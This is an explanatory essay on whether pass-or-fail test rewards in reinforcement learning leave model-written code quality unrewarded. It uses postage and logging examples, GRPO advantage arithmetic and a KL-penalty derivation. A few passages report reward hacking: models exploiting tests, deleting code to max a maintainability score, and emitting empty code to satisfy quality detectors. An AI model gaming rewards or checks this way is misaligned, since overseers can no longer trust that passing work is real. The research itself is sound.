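# Why pass-or-fail test rewards leave code quality unrewarded

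## Code quality and the three kinds of training

A coding model is a large language model, a neural network that generates text piece by piece, trained to write software. Part of that training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes well-rewarded attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from hidden tests, which are automatic checks of a program's behaviour that the model does not see while writing the program. In the simplest version of this test reward, a program gets 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Critics argue that this reward depends only on a program's behaviour under test, so readable and well-organised code gets nothing extra and models come to write worse code. Judging that argument requires care with terms, because people use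 "code quality" for several properties and assess them with measures that often give conflicting results.

### Two programs with the same test results

Suppose a shop wants a function that adds up the postage, in cents, on a list of parcels. A parcel of up to 1 kg costs 400, one of up to 5 kg costs 700, and a heavier one costs 1,200. Express delivery adds 300 per parcel. Here is one solution in Python:

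```python
PRICE_BANDS = [(1, 400), (5, 700), (float("inf"), 1200)]  # (max kg, cents)
EXPRESS_SURCHARGE = 300

def parcel_cost(kg, express):
    if kg <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    surcharge = EXPRESS_SURCHARGE if express else 0
    for max_kg, price in PRICE_BANDS:
        if kg <= max_kg:
            return price + surcharge

def total_cost(weights, express):
    return sum(parcel_cost(kg, express) for kg in weights)
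```

And here is another:

```python
def total_cost(w, e):
    t = 0
    for x in w:
        if e:
            if x > 1:
                if x > 5:
                    t += 1500
                else:
                    t += 1000
            else:
                t += 700
        else:
            if x > 1:
                if x > 5:
                    t += 1200
                else:
                    t += 700
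            else:
                t += 400
    return t
```

Suppose the hidden tests check that a single 0.5 kg parcel costs 400, that parcels of 3 kg and 8 kg together cost 1,900, and that parcels of 0.5 kg and 6 kg sent express cost 2,200. Both programs pass, so each gets a test reward of 1.

Functional correctness is whether a program does what its user asked for, and one judges it by running the program. The two programs are equally correct as far as these tests check. Code quality covers properties beyond correctness, including readability and modularity. Readability is how easily a person can follow the code. The muddled program is harder to follow partly because a reader has to work out what `w`, `e`, `t` and `x` stand for. Modularity is how far a program divides into parts that someone can understand and change separately. The clear program prices one parcel in its own function,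 while the muddled one does everything inside a single loop.

Maintainability is how easily programmers can understand, change and extend code later. If the shop raises the express surcharge to 350, a programmer has to change one number in the clear program but three in the muddled one. One of those three, 700, is also the ordinary price of a medium parcel, so a careless search-and-replace would change that price by mistake.

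Robustness is whether code behaves sensibly on inputs and failures that its author did not list. If someone mistypes a weight as −2, the clear program stops with a message, while the muddled one charges 400 and carries on. Robustness is easier to test than the other properties. Adding a negative weight to the hidden tests makes this piece of robustness part of functional correctness, but no input to the function can show whether its author wrote `w` or `weights`.

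The standard quality model for these properties is ISO/IEC 25010, from two international standards bodies. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Functional correctness falls under functional suitability, modularity under maintainability, and robustness mostly under reliability. Readability is not listed separately. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code, places it under maintainability, within the standard's headings for how easily people can analyse and modify a product.

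### Instruments and their faults

Most measurement of code quality relies on static analysers, which examine code without running it. The simplest are linters, which flag breaches of convention such as bad names, overlong lines and unused variables. Other analysers look for code smells, patterns that tend to make later changes harder, such as the two near-identical price ladders in the muddled program. Researchers then turn the findings into a score. *PreMaQ* (2026) weights the messages from Pylint, a Python linter, by type, divides the total by the number of statements and subtracts the result from a maximum of 10. Because of the division, the same faults lower the score less in a longer program, so padding the code improves its score.

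Results also depend on which faults a tool looks for. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures maintainability with a Python type checker, which flags any function that does not declare the types of its inputs and outputs. A program passes only if the checker flags nothing. Neither postage program declares types, so both would fail, although one is far easier to change.

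Cognitive complexity measures how hard a function is to follow because of its branches and nesting. SonarSource, a maker of code-analysis tools, introduced it in 2017. Each branch or loop adds a point, and a nested one adds a further point for every level it sits inside. By those rules the muddled program scores 22 and the clear one 5. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which scores correlated with how long people took to understand code and how hard they found it. The results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly.

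An older composite, the maintainability index, has a worse record. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) gives the version that Microsoft built into its Visual Studio editor in 2011:

$$\text{MI} = \max\left(0,\ (171 - 5.2\ln HV - 0.23\,CC - 16.2\ln LoC)\times\frac{100}{171}\right)$$

Here *HV* is Halstead volume, a measure of size built from counts of operators and operands, *CC* is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, and *LoC* is lines of code. Two of the three penalties are therefore for size. A program that does next to nothing, with all three quantities equal to 1, scores 99.9 out of 100. Kadam lists deleting code to get a perfect maintainability score among the documented ways of gaming analysers. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues trained a model only on quality, as measured by their own detectors, it learned to produce empty code or bare comments.

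Code size is a problem for the maintainability index even when nobody games it. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) found that keeping methods within 24 lines largely controls their complexity, readability and maintainability-index scores. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) cites a case study in which simple size measures tracked maintainability better than the index did. It is therefore unsurprising that different measures can give opposite results for the same code. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared solutions by 20 models with human solutions to the same problems. Fifteen of the models beat the humans on Pylint's score, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models' code looks tidy but has needlessly complex logic, which may be right but relies heavily on the index.

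*MaintainCoder* (2025) takes a more direct approach by changing the requirements and testing how well the code can be adapted to them. This comes closest to the definition of maintainability, but a person or another model has to modify the code, so the result depends partly on their skill.

Model judges are language models that score code. They cost little to run and can assess qualities no formula covers, such as whether a name is apt. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models' ratings of 656 snippets with earlier ratings by developers or students. The correlation between model and human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, was 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for graphics processors. The models called 65% of snippets readable, against 44% for the humans. The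 Python figure deserves some caution because it pools ten models, six of them small and none current, and because the human raters called fewer than 2% of the Python snippets unreadable, which left little variation for any judge to match. Still, 0.02 is a poor basis for treating a judge's score as a substitute for human opinion. Kadam adds that judges change their scores after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments.

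Human reviewers remain the reference standard, but they are expensive and do not always agree. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) found that no existing readability formula correlated significantly with human ratings, and that the human raters were inconsistent with one another. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* examined the datasets behind such formulas and found contradictions in up to a third of the developers' evaluations it checked. Inconsistent human ratings may therefore explain some of the weak correlation between judges and people. Kadam advises combining instruments and keeping at least one out of the training process, and Kadam's own experiments show why. Feeding an analyser's complaints back to four models reduced the number of complaints, but for all four, a model judge rated the resulting code lower than code picked from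 several independent attempts.

### Imitation, preference and tests

Imitation training teaches a model to predict existing text or code. Pretraining uses an enormous body of it and adjusts the model to give each next fragment a higher probability. Fine-tuning does the same with a much smaller set of example answers that developers have chosen or written. The model learns to reproduce the variable names and layout along with the logic, so it imitates the quality of the examples, whether good or bad.

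Preference training moves a model toward answers that people rate higher. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The coding model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training can reward readability if the people comparing answers notice it and care about it. The reward is only as good as their judgements, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of rewards for programming, warns that learned evaluators may drift as models change.

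Test-reinforced training is reinforcement learning driven mainly by test rewards. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) describes the usual set-up. Each task, such as writing a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, comes with a set of tests. The model writes several programs for the task, the developers' system runs them against the tests, and a program that fails even one test counts as wrong. The GRPO algorithm then compares the programs' rewards and shifts the model toward those with higher rewards. The method is easy to run on a very large scale because nobody has to write a reference solution or read the code.

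After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples, then apply preference training, then train it with rewards from tests. The later stages often overlap, and some methods mix them in a single run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* describes one method that gives a preference reward only after a program has run successfully. The order matters for the dispute because training with test rewards starts from a policy, meaning a probability distribution over the programs the model may write, that already favors some styles over others.

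### The argument and its two claims

Set out in steps, the critics' argument runs as follows.

1. In test-reinforced training, the reward depends only on the results of hidden tests.
2. Code quality does not affect those results.
3. What training does not reward, a model does not learn, or loses.

A reward based only on passing tests leaves code quality unrewarded by definition. It is less clear whether commercial models are trained this way. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) states that models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 relied on signals that also reward readability, efficiency and security. Companies publish little about their rewards, so outsiders can seldom check such statements or the critics' assumption that the rewards ignore code quality.

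The premise about quality holds exactly for the postage programs, which behave alike on every tested input, but it is too strong as a general rule. Tests can check robustness, as with the negative weight. Programmers, human or AI, may also make more mistakes in tangled code than in clear code, in which case quality would affect test results indirectly.

Most of the difficulty lies in the last premise, which uses "or" to join two different claims. The neglect claim is that test rewards give code quality no direct training signal. This follows from the first two premises alone, and one can check it for any given system by looking at how the developers compute the reward. The decline claim is that training on test rewards makes code quality worse than it was before that training. This does not follow from the same premises, because a model that already wrote postage functions in the clear style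 still earns 1 for them, and nothing in the reward favours the muddled style. For quality to fall, something else has to push it down, such as muddled programs passing slightly more often or a general drift in the model's habits during training.

Writers on the subject easily move from claiming that test rewards neglect code quality to claiming that they cause poor quality. Robeyns and Aitchison first observe that test rewards "lack any notion of software quality", then conclude that poor quality in model-written code "often stems from" training that puts test results first. Their experiment compares models trained with and without an added quality reward, which is a good way to measure what the extra reward achieves but does not establish whether the models without it got worse.

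To show that test-reinforced training lowers code quality, a study has to compare the same model before and after that training, on the same tasks, using measures that program length alone does not affect. Comparing this year's model with last year's gives weaker evidence, since the two also differ in size, data and every other stage of training. Direct evidence is scarce. Reinforcement learning has well-documented side effects, such as longer answers and programs that exploit the tests, but Kadam searched the literature up to October 2026 and found no study that measured these as effects on code quality.

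## What a hidden-test reward measures and what it misses

Published training recipes describe how developers compute the reward in enough detail to check the neglect claim.

### One training step

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model, including a stage of reinforcement learning on 29,405 Python problems, many of them from programming contests. In each step of that stage, the model writes 64 attempts at each of 128 problems, which makes 8,192 programs. The training system takes the last block of Python code from each answer, ignores the rest, and runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage. It checks every attempt at a problem against the same hidden tests, of which there are at most 50. A program that passes them all gets 1 and any other gets 0. The system then compares the attempts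 at each problem with one another and adjusts the model accordingly.

The same team also trained the model on tasks where it works as an agent, using shell commands to explore and edit a set of files. The system copies the tests into the sandbox only after the model has finished, runs them on the final files, and again gives a reward of 1 or 0.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching version of a test-based reward function in about twenty lines. It saves the program and the tests as two files, runs a standard testing tool and reads the exit code, a number that shows whether the run succeeded. The reward is 1.0 if the run succeeds and 0.0 if it fails or takes more than three seconds. The function never examines the program's text, so a variable name or a comment can affect the reward only if it changes what happens when the program runs.

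### Comparison within the group

GRPO, the algorithm that Robeyns and Aitchison used, converts the rewards in a group of attempts into advantages. An advantage is a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, training pushes on one program. For program *i* with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight versions of the postage function and five pass. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each passing program gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The advantages add up to zero, because five times 0.77 balances three times 1.29.

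If the clear and the muddled postage programs are both among the five that pass, each gets +0.77. A program as tidy as the clear one but with a wrong price in its table gets −1.29. These values depend on how many other attempts pass. A muddled program that is the only one of eight to pass gets +2.65, while a clean program in a group of eight where seven pass gets +0.38.

Developers compute the advantage in slightly different ways. Chang and colleagues give a formula that divides by the sample standard deviation, which would make the figures +0.72 and −1.21. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, a paper from the Chinese company Xiaomi, leave out this division, which would make them +0.375 and −0.625. All the passing programs tie in each variant. Dong and colleagues say this tie is why binary test rewards give a model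 no signal to prefer clean, targeted changes over changes full of unnecessary code.

When all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so each program's advantage is zero however much the programs differ in quality. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that such a group contributes nothing to the update, and the same holds when every program fails. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these cases zero-variance prompts. A KL penalty, an optional term that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, may still shift the model a little, but it does not depend on the tests.

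To save computing time, many developers remove tasks that the model already solves reliably. Before their coding stage, Chang and colleagues had the model attempt each problem four times and dropped every problem it solved all four times. But these are the tasks where code quality is the main thing left to improve.

### Two patches that print the same warning

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, from a real project, of the kind of difference a test reward misses. It describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided what a solution needs before they would accept it. In one task, a C++ program prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to send them all through a new helper function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix `warning:` and always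 writes to standard error, the channel programs normally use for error messages.

Some warnings run to several lines. The maintainers wanted the model to chain all the lines onto one call of the helper, as in this example with an invented message:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, consistently used the helper for the opening line only and wrote the others directly to `std::cerr`, which is C++'s name for standard error:

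```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Some tools may reject the result.\n";
```

A user sees the same text with either patch. The chained patch sends every line wherever the helper sends its output. The mixed patch sends only the first line of each long warning through the helper and writes the rest directly to `std::cerr`, so it relies on the two being the same channel. If a maintainer later redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a log file, a chained warning moves there whole, but a mixed one leaves everything after its first line on the screen.

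One can argue about how bad this is. According to the task description, warnings always go to standard error, so the assumption was true when the model relied on it. But the maintainers still required the chained form for acceptance.

Hidden tests for this feature would run the program and compare its printed output with the expected text. Let $B(p)$ be the behaviour of a program $p$, meaning its output on every possible input. A test reward is a function $f$ of behaviour, $R(p) = f(B(p))$, so if $B(p) = B(q)$, then $R(p) = R(q)$ whatever $f$ is. Adding tests or making them stricter changes only $f$, so it cannot give the two patches different rewards. The postage programs, however, handle a negative weight differently, so adding a test of that case would distinguish them.

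### Quality that tests can reward

A test reward can reflect any aspect of quality that shows in a program's behaviour, if someone writes the right test. Robustness is the clearest example. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that an existing training set had about 100 tests per problem, but many were similar. Its replacement has about 200 per problem, and they are more varied and expose hidden faults in a program's logic. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a similar effort on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. The rejected patches would have earned full reward under the original tests.

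Time limits make the reward depend partly on efficiency. *CWM* (2025), on a coding model from Meta, describes a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test within set limits on time and memory, and −1 otherwise. A slow algorithm fails if the tests include a large enough input. But a program that needs a tenth of the allowed time gets the same reward as one that barely finishes in time.

Regression tests check that a change has not broken what already worked. In repository tasks they can be part of the pass condition, so a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks another feature gets a reward of 0. This somewhat discourages unnecessary changes to other code, but it protects only behaviour that the project has tests for.

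Maintainability is harder to test because it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. A tester can check part of it by making such a change. For the warnings, a test could replace `LOG_WARNING()` with a version that writes to another channel, rebuild the program and check that the whole message arrives there. The chained patch would pass and the mixed one would fail. But someone has to think of the change beforehand and write a replacement that works with whatever code the model produced.

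Another approach is to check the source code. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Needle in the Repo*, built 21 small C++ projects and paired functional tests with structural checks. In one task, the model must extend an `add` function from whole numbers to three more number types. Most of the 23 model set-ups tested copied the function once for each type. The copies pass every functional test but fail the structural check, which requires one general definition that would also work for any type added later.

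The paper reports that 64 of 483 submissions passed the functional tests but failed the structural check, although its case-by-case table adds up to only 32. Another 175 submissions passed both. On these figures, between 15% and 27% of the code that a test reward would have accepted had the structural fault. Zhu and colleagues designed the tasks to make a shortcut tempting, so the share in everyday work could be quite different.

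Such checks take a lot of work and do not transfer. One of them searches for `std::stoi`, a C++ function that converts text to a number, because its presence in the new code suggests that the model has written a second parser when the project already had one. This search would be useless in another project, and a model trained against it could learn to avoid the function's name and still write the second parser. Lu and colleagues report that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of FrontierCode's 150 tasks. At that rate, nobody is going to write such checks by hand for the 29,405 problems in the Amazon team's coding stage.

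Strict tests can also reject good code. In the project to strengthen SWE-bench Verified, the developers found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference solution, and they had to revise or remove those tests. Lu and colleagues mention tests that require an exact error message or function name. Such a test makes naming affect the reward, but it rewards guessing the name the reference author chose, whether or not that name is good. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for unfair tests by relaxing them and regrading the patches that had failed. This method needs careful controls, since a weaker test passes more patches whether or not the original was unfair.

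### Quality that tests cannot reward

Deleting a helpful comment, renaming `weights` to `w`, or merging two short functions into a long one with the same interface doesn't change how a program runs. By the argument about $B(p)$, no set of behavioural tests can reward the better version in any of these cases. Such tests can therefore reward almost no aspect of readability, and they can reward consistency with a project's conventions only where a convention affects behaviour.

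A developer can still assess these properties automatically, but only with a grader that reads the code. FrontierCode uses linters, limits on a patch's size and the files it may change, and a language model that reviews the patch against written criteria. If used as a training reward, the language model's review would be a rubric reward rather than a test reward, and it would introduce the weaknesses of model judges.

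Some evidence suggests that maintainers care about things the tests leave out. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified whether they would merge AI-written patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and would have rejected about half of those that passed. Maintainers also reject patches for bugs that the tests missed, so this doesn't mean that half of the patches were badly written. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists both kinds of problem among those a test-passing patch can contain, including duplicated logic, needless complexity, fragile assumptions and poor error handling.

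### How common correctness-only rewards are

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* surveys the rewards used in more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. Seven of the papers train models to write programs from a description, and eight train models to resolve reported issues in a repository. Nine of these fifteen use only rewards that come from compiling code or running tests, which the survey calls execution rewards. The proportion in all published work is probably higher, because the survey left out papers that used a generic success reward without analysing it.

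The other six papers mostly do not reward quality either. PPO-Coder adds a reward for structural similarity to a reference solution, which may teach the model the reference's style, good or bad. Posterior-GRPO adds a score for the reasoning the model writes before its code. DeepSWE uses a verifier to choose among finished solutions, but not to compute the training reward.

None of the seven reinforcement learning stages in the Amazon team's pipeline targets code quality. The two coding stages use only tests. The last stage uses a reward model, but the developers aimed it at concise, helpful and harmless answers and trained it on a public set of general conversation prompts.

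Some rewards do depend on more than whether the tests pass. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that raw pass-or-fail results were too noisy because some problems had few tests. Its developers trained a reward model on the test results and used that model's scores instead. A reward model scores the program's text, so style can affect the score, but only as far as it helps predict whether the program will pass. Robeyns and Aitchison added a code-quality score to their reward in 2025 and knew of no earlier work that had combined code quality with test results. *Option-GRPO* (2026) gives small bonuses for avoiding redundant code and for not rewriting functions that a library already provides. Dong and colleagues have a language model rank the passing programs and shift credit toward the better ones. Their method works only on groups in which some programs fail,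 so it doesn't encourage cleaner code on tasks that the model always solves.

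## How a training update treats style that does not affect the tests

When a clean program and a messy one both pass, a test reward gives them the same advantage. The update may still shift the balance between clean and messy code, depending on how it changes the model's probabilities.

Describe each program by its behaviour *f*, meaning everything about it that can affect the tests, and its style *s*, meaning everything else. Style in this sense covers names and layout, and also any robustness that the tests fail to check. The policy π, the model's probability distribution over programs, then splits into two factors:

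$$\pi(f,s)=\pi(f)\,\pi(s\mid f)$$

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a program with behaviour *f*, and the second is the probability that such a program has style *s*.

### The expected update

A test reward depends only on behaviour, so write it as *r(f)*. The average reward is

$$J=\sum_f\sum_s \pi(f)\,\pi(s\mid f)\,r(f)=\sum_f \pi(f)\,r(f)$$

Style drops out of the average reward *J* because, for any one behaviour *f*, the probabilities π(*s*|*f*) of the possible styles *s* add up to 1. Training moves the model's parameters along the gradient of *J*, the direction that raises average reward fastest. If some parameters affect only π(*s*|*f*), changing them leaves *J* the same, so their gradient is zero and training along it does not change them.

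The gradient is zero only on average, however. A real update uses sampled programs, and each one contributes its reward multiplied by ∇log π(*f*,*s*), which is the sum of a behaviour term and a style term. When a messy program passes, its style term makes messy code more likely, and when a clean program passes, its style term makes clean code more likely. Averaged over the styles the model might have used, these terms cancel:

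$$\sum_s \pi(s\mid f)\,r(f)\,\nabla\log\pi(s\mid f)=r(f)\,\nabla\sum_s\pi(s\mid f)=r(f)\,\nabla 1=0$$

GRPO uses advantages instead of raw rewards, but the advantages depend only on which programs in the group passed, so the style terms still cancel on average.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every policy whose programs all pass earns the maximum average reward. Among these policies, one that writes a single program over and over scores the same as one that keeps all the variety of the starting model. The reward therefore doesn't push a model toward messier code, or toward cleaner code if its code is already messy.

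### The optimum under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks this tie. It subtracts from the average reward a multiple β of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π₀. With *y* standing for a whole program, training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. Differentiate with respect to each probability π(*y*), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and set the result to zero:

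$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the total 1. Now put behaviour and style back in. The exponential factor is the same for every style of a given behaviour, so it cancels when we compare styles, and π\*(*s*|*f*) = π₀(*s*|*f*). Among programs that behave alike, the trained model uses each style exactly as often as the starting model did. Neglect therefore does not imply decline.

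GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the same is true of any two answers with equal rewards. The ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value whatever β is. The researchers regard this as a defect, since they want training to promote correct answers that the starting model seldom gives. For code quality, this means training cannot make messy code more likely relative to equally successful clean code, but if the starting model produces the messy version more often, the trained model will too.

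*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability given new evidence. The starting model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the mathematics to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

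On this view, β sets how strongly the evidence counts. As β falls toward zero, the update becomes ordinary conditioning, which discards the programs that fail and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. Passing is then evidence about a program's style only if one style passed more often than another in the starting model.

### An example with 70% clean code

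In this example with invented numbers, a model writes clean code 70% of the time, and 50% of it passes the tests. It writes messy code the other 30% of the time, and 60% of that passes. Messy code might pass more often because, for example, copying a working function can be less risky than reorganising it.

The starting model therefore writes clean passing programs 35% of the time (0.7 × 0.5) and messy passing programs 18% of the time (0.3 × 0.6). With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the weight of every passing program by e² ≈ 7.39 and leaves the weight of failing programs unchanged. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the second row of the table.

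| | Clean, passes | Clean, fails | Messy, passes | Messy, fails | All messy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 35% | 35% | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 59% | 8% | 30% | 3% | 33% |
| Limit as β falls to 0 | 66% | 0% | 34% | 0% | 34% |

At β = 0.5, the pass rate rises from 53% to 89%, while the messy share rises only from 30% to 33%. Quality declines because messy programs pass more often than clean ones, but even with the weakest penalty the messy share cannot exceed 34%, which was its share of the passing programs at the start (18 out of 53).

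Training can multiply the odds of messy code by at most the ratio of its pass rate to that of clean code. In the example, the odds start at 3 to 7 and the ratio is 1.2. If messy code passed twice as often as clean code, the ceiling on its share would be 46%.

### When the model cannot improve within a style

That ceiling assumes the model can learn to pass more often in both styles. Suppose it can't, so that clean code always passes half the time and messy code always passes 60% of the time. Training can then raise the reward only by changing the messy share *m*, and the average reward is

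$$J(m)=0.5(1-m)+0.6m=0.5+0.1m$$

With no KL penalty, a larger share of messy code always raises the pass rate, so training pushes that share toward 100%. This eliminates clean code and raises the pass rate from 53% to 60%.

A KL penalty keeps the share of messy code below 100%. In this version of the example, the odds of messy code settle at (3/7) × exp(0.1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. That gives a share of 34% at β = 0.5 and 54% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which Robeyns and Aitchison used when they trained small models on Python problems, the share is almost exactly 100%. GX-Chen and colleagues do a similar calculation for two answers that the starting model gives equally often. When the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better-rewarded answer ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

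Other work on reinforcement learning finds the same pattern. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward, and notes that a KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it and needs careful tuning. *Rate or Fate* (2026) analyses training with unreliable rewards and proves that any positive penalty produces a stable mixture of good and bad answers. But as the penalty shrinks, the mixture can get arbitrarily close to all bad answers.

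A real model probably falls between the two versions of the example. On tasks where it is learning to pass in both styles, the pull toward messy code weakens as the two pass rates approach 100%. On tasks that stay hard, the gap between the pass rates can persist and keep pulling the model toward messy code. So a small penalty gives almost no protection where switching style is the easiest way to earn more reward.

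### Random drift in small groups

The style terms cancel on average, but each training step uses only a sample. In the earlier GRPO group, five of eight programs pass, and each of the five has an advantage of +0.77. Suppose messy code makes up 34% of the model's passing programs, as in the example, and a single parameter, the log-odds of messy code, controls that share. Each messy program that passes pushes this parameter up by 0.66 × 0.77, and each clean one that passes pushes it down by 0.34 × 0.77.

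The pushes add up to −0.54 if one of the five is messy and +1.01 if three are. The average over many groups is zero, but any particular group moves the model one way or the other. The next group comes from the changed model, so the share of messy code follows a random walk, with nothing to bring it back to where it started.

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the learning of a simple policy as a steady movement toward better-rewarded actions combined with random diffusion from noise. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that, for one kind of update on a choice among a few actions, noise gives the learner a fixed chance of drawing the same action forever. If a model stops sampling a style, that style can't earn reward, so without a KL penalty there is little to bring it back.

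Large batches reduce random drift in style. The Amazon team's coding stage used thousands of programs in each step, and if the same parameters control style across all of them, most of the noise averages out. Drift is also random in direction, so it could make one developer's model messier and another's cleaner. By itself, it can't explain a decline in code quality common to many models.

### Why the commoner program gains more

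Ordinary policy gradients also have a bias that does not average out. A language model assigns a score to each possible next fragment of text and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Treat whole programs the same way, with one score *z* for each. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) gives the exact gradient for such a policy:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j}=\pi_j\,(r_j-J)$$

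The push on a program's score is proportional to the probability the program already has. In the example, the average reward *J* starts at 0.53, so a passing program's reward of 1 is 0.47 above average. The push is 0.35 × 0.47 ≈ 0.16 on clean passing programs and 0.18 × 0.47 ≈ 0.08 on messy ones. Both kinds earn the same reward, but the clean kind gains about twice as much because it was already about twice as likely.

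In the example, repeating these exact updates with no KL penalty lowers the messy share, even though messy code had the higher pass rate at the start. By the time 90% of programs pass, about 18% of the passing ones are messy, down from 34%. If the model had begun with mostly messy code, the same bias could have made its code messier.

The bias comes from the way the policy turns parameters into probabilities. A variant called the natural policy gradient corrects for this, so the probabilities of two equally rewarded programs grow by the same factor. Standard recipes for training language models do not use this variant.

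He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, found the bias in a language model they trained with GRPO to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts or rejects each proof. The model wrote 32 proofs per theorem, and for the first 800 theorems the researchers ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the starting model. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never raised that of the least likely. They argue that the GRPO objective does not itself favour likely proofs, and they suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Taking several optimiser steps on each batch instead of one reduced the bias.

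The result is about proofs rather than code style, so it is only indirect evidence here. It suggests that a model's most common habits, good or bad, tend to become even more common among the answers that pass. If so, the model's style before reinforcement learning matters a great deal.

### Parameters shared between style and behaviour

In a neural network, the same weights determine both the algorithm and the variable names, so an update that makes correct behaviour more likely also changes style, even though the reward does not depend on style. This differs from the neglect derivation, in which some parameters control only style.

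Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a way to calculate such side effects. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer *i*. If training takes a small step of size η on answer *j*, which has advantage $A_j$, the log-probability of answer *i* changes by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_i)\approx\eta\,A_j\,U_i\cdot U_j$$

The last factor, a dot product, is positive when the two answers depend on the weights in similar ways, and rewarding one answer then makes the other more likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) does a similar calculation across problems, so a reward on one task can change the answers to another. A model rewarded for a contest solution with one-letter variable names might start using such names in a web application, even though the names had no effect on the contest tests.

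Huang and colleagues compared correct answers to mathematics problems to see whether this coupling reflects similarities a person would recognise. Pairs that used the same solution method were much more strongly coupled than pairs that used different methods, which were weakly or negatively coupled. Coding styles may well behave similarly, but the experiment did not test them.

The algebra doesn't determine the direction of these side effects. Rewarding correctness should make code tidier if earlier training tied correctness to tidy code, or longer and more defensive if it tied correctness to that style. The version of the example in which neither style can improve is an extreme case of this coupling, because the model can pass more often there only by writing messy code more often.

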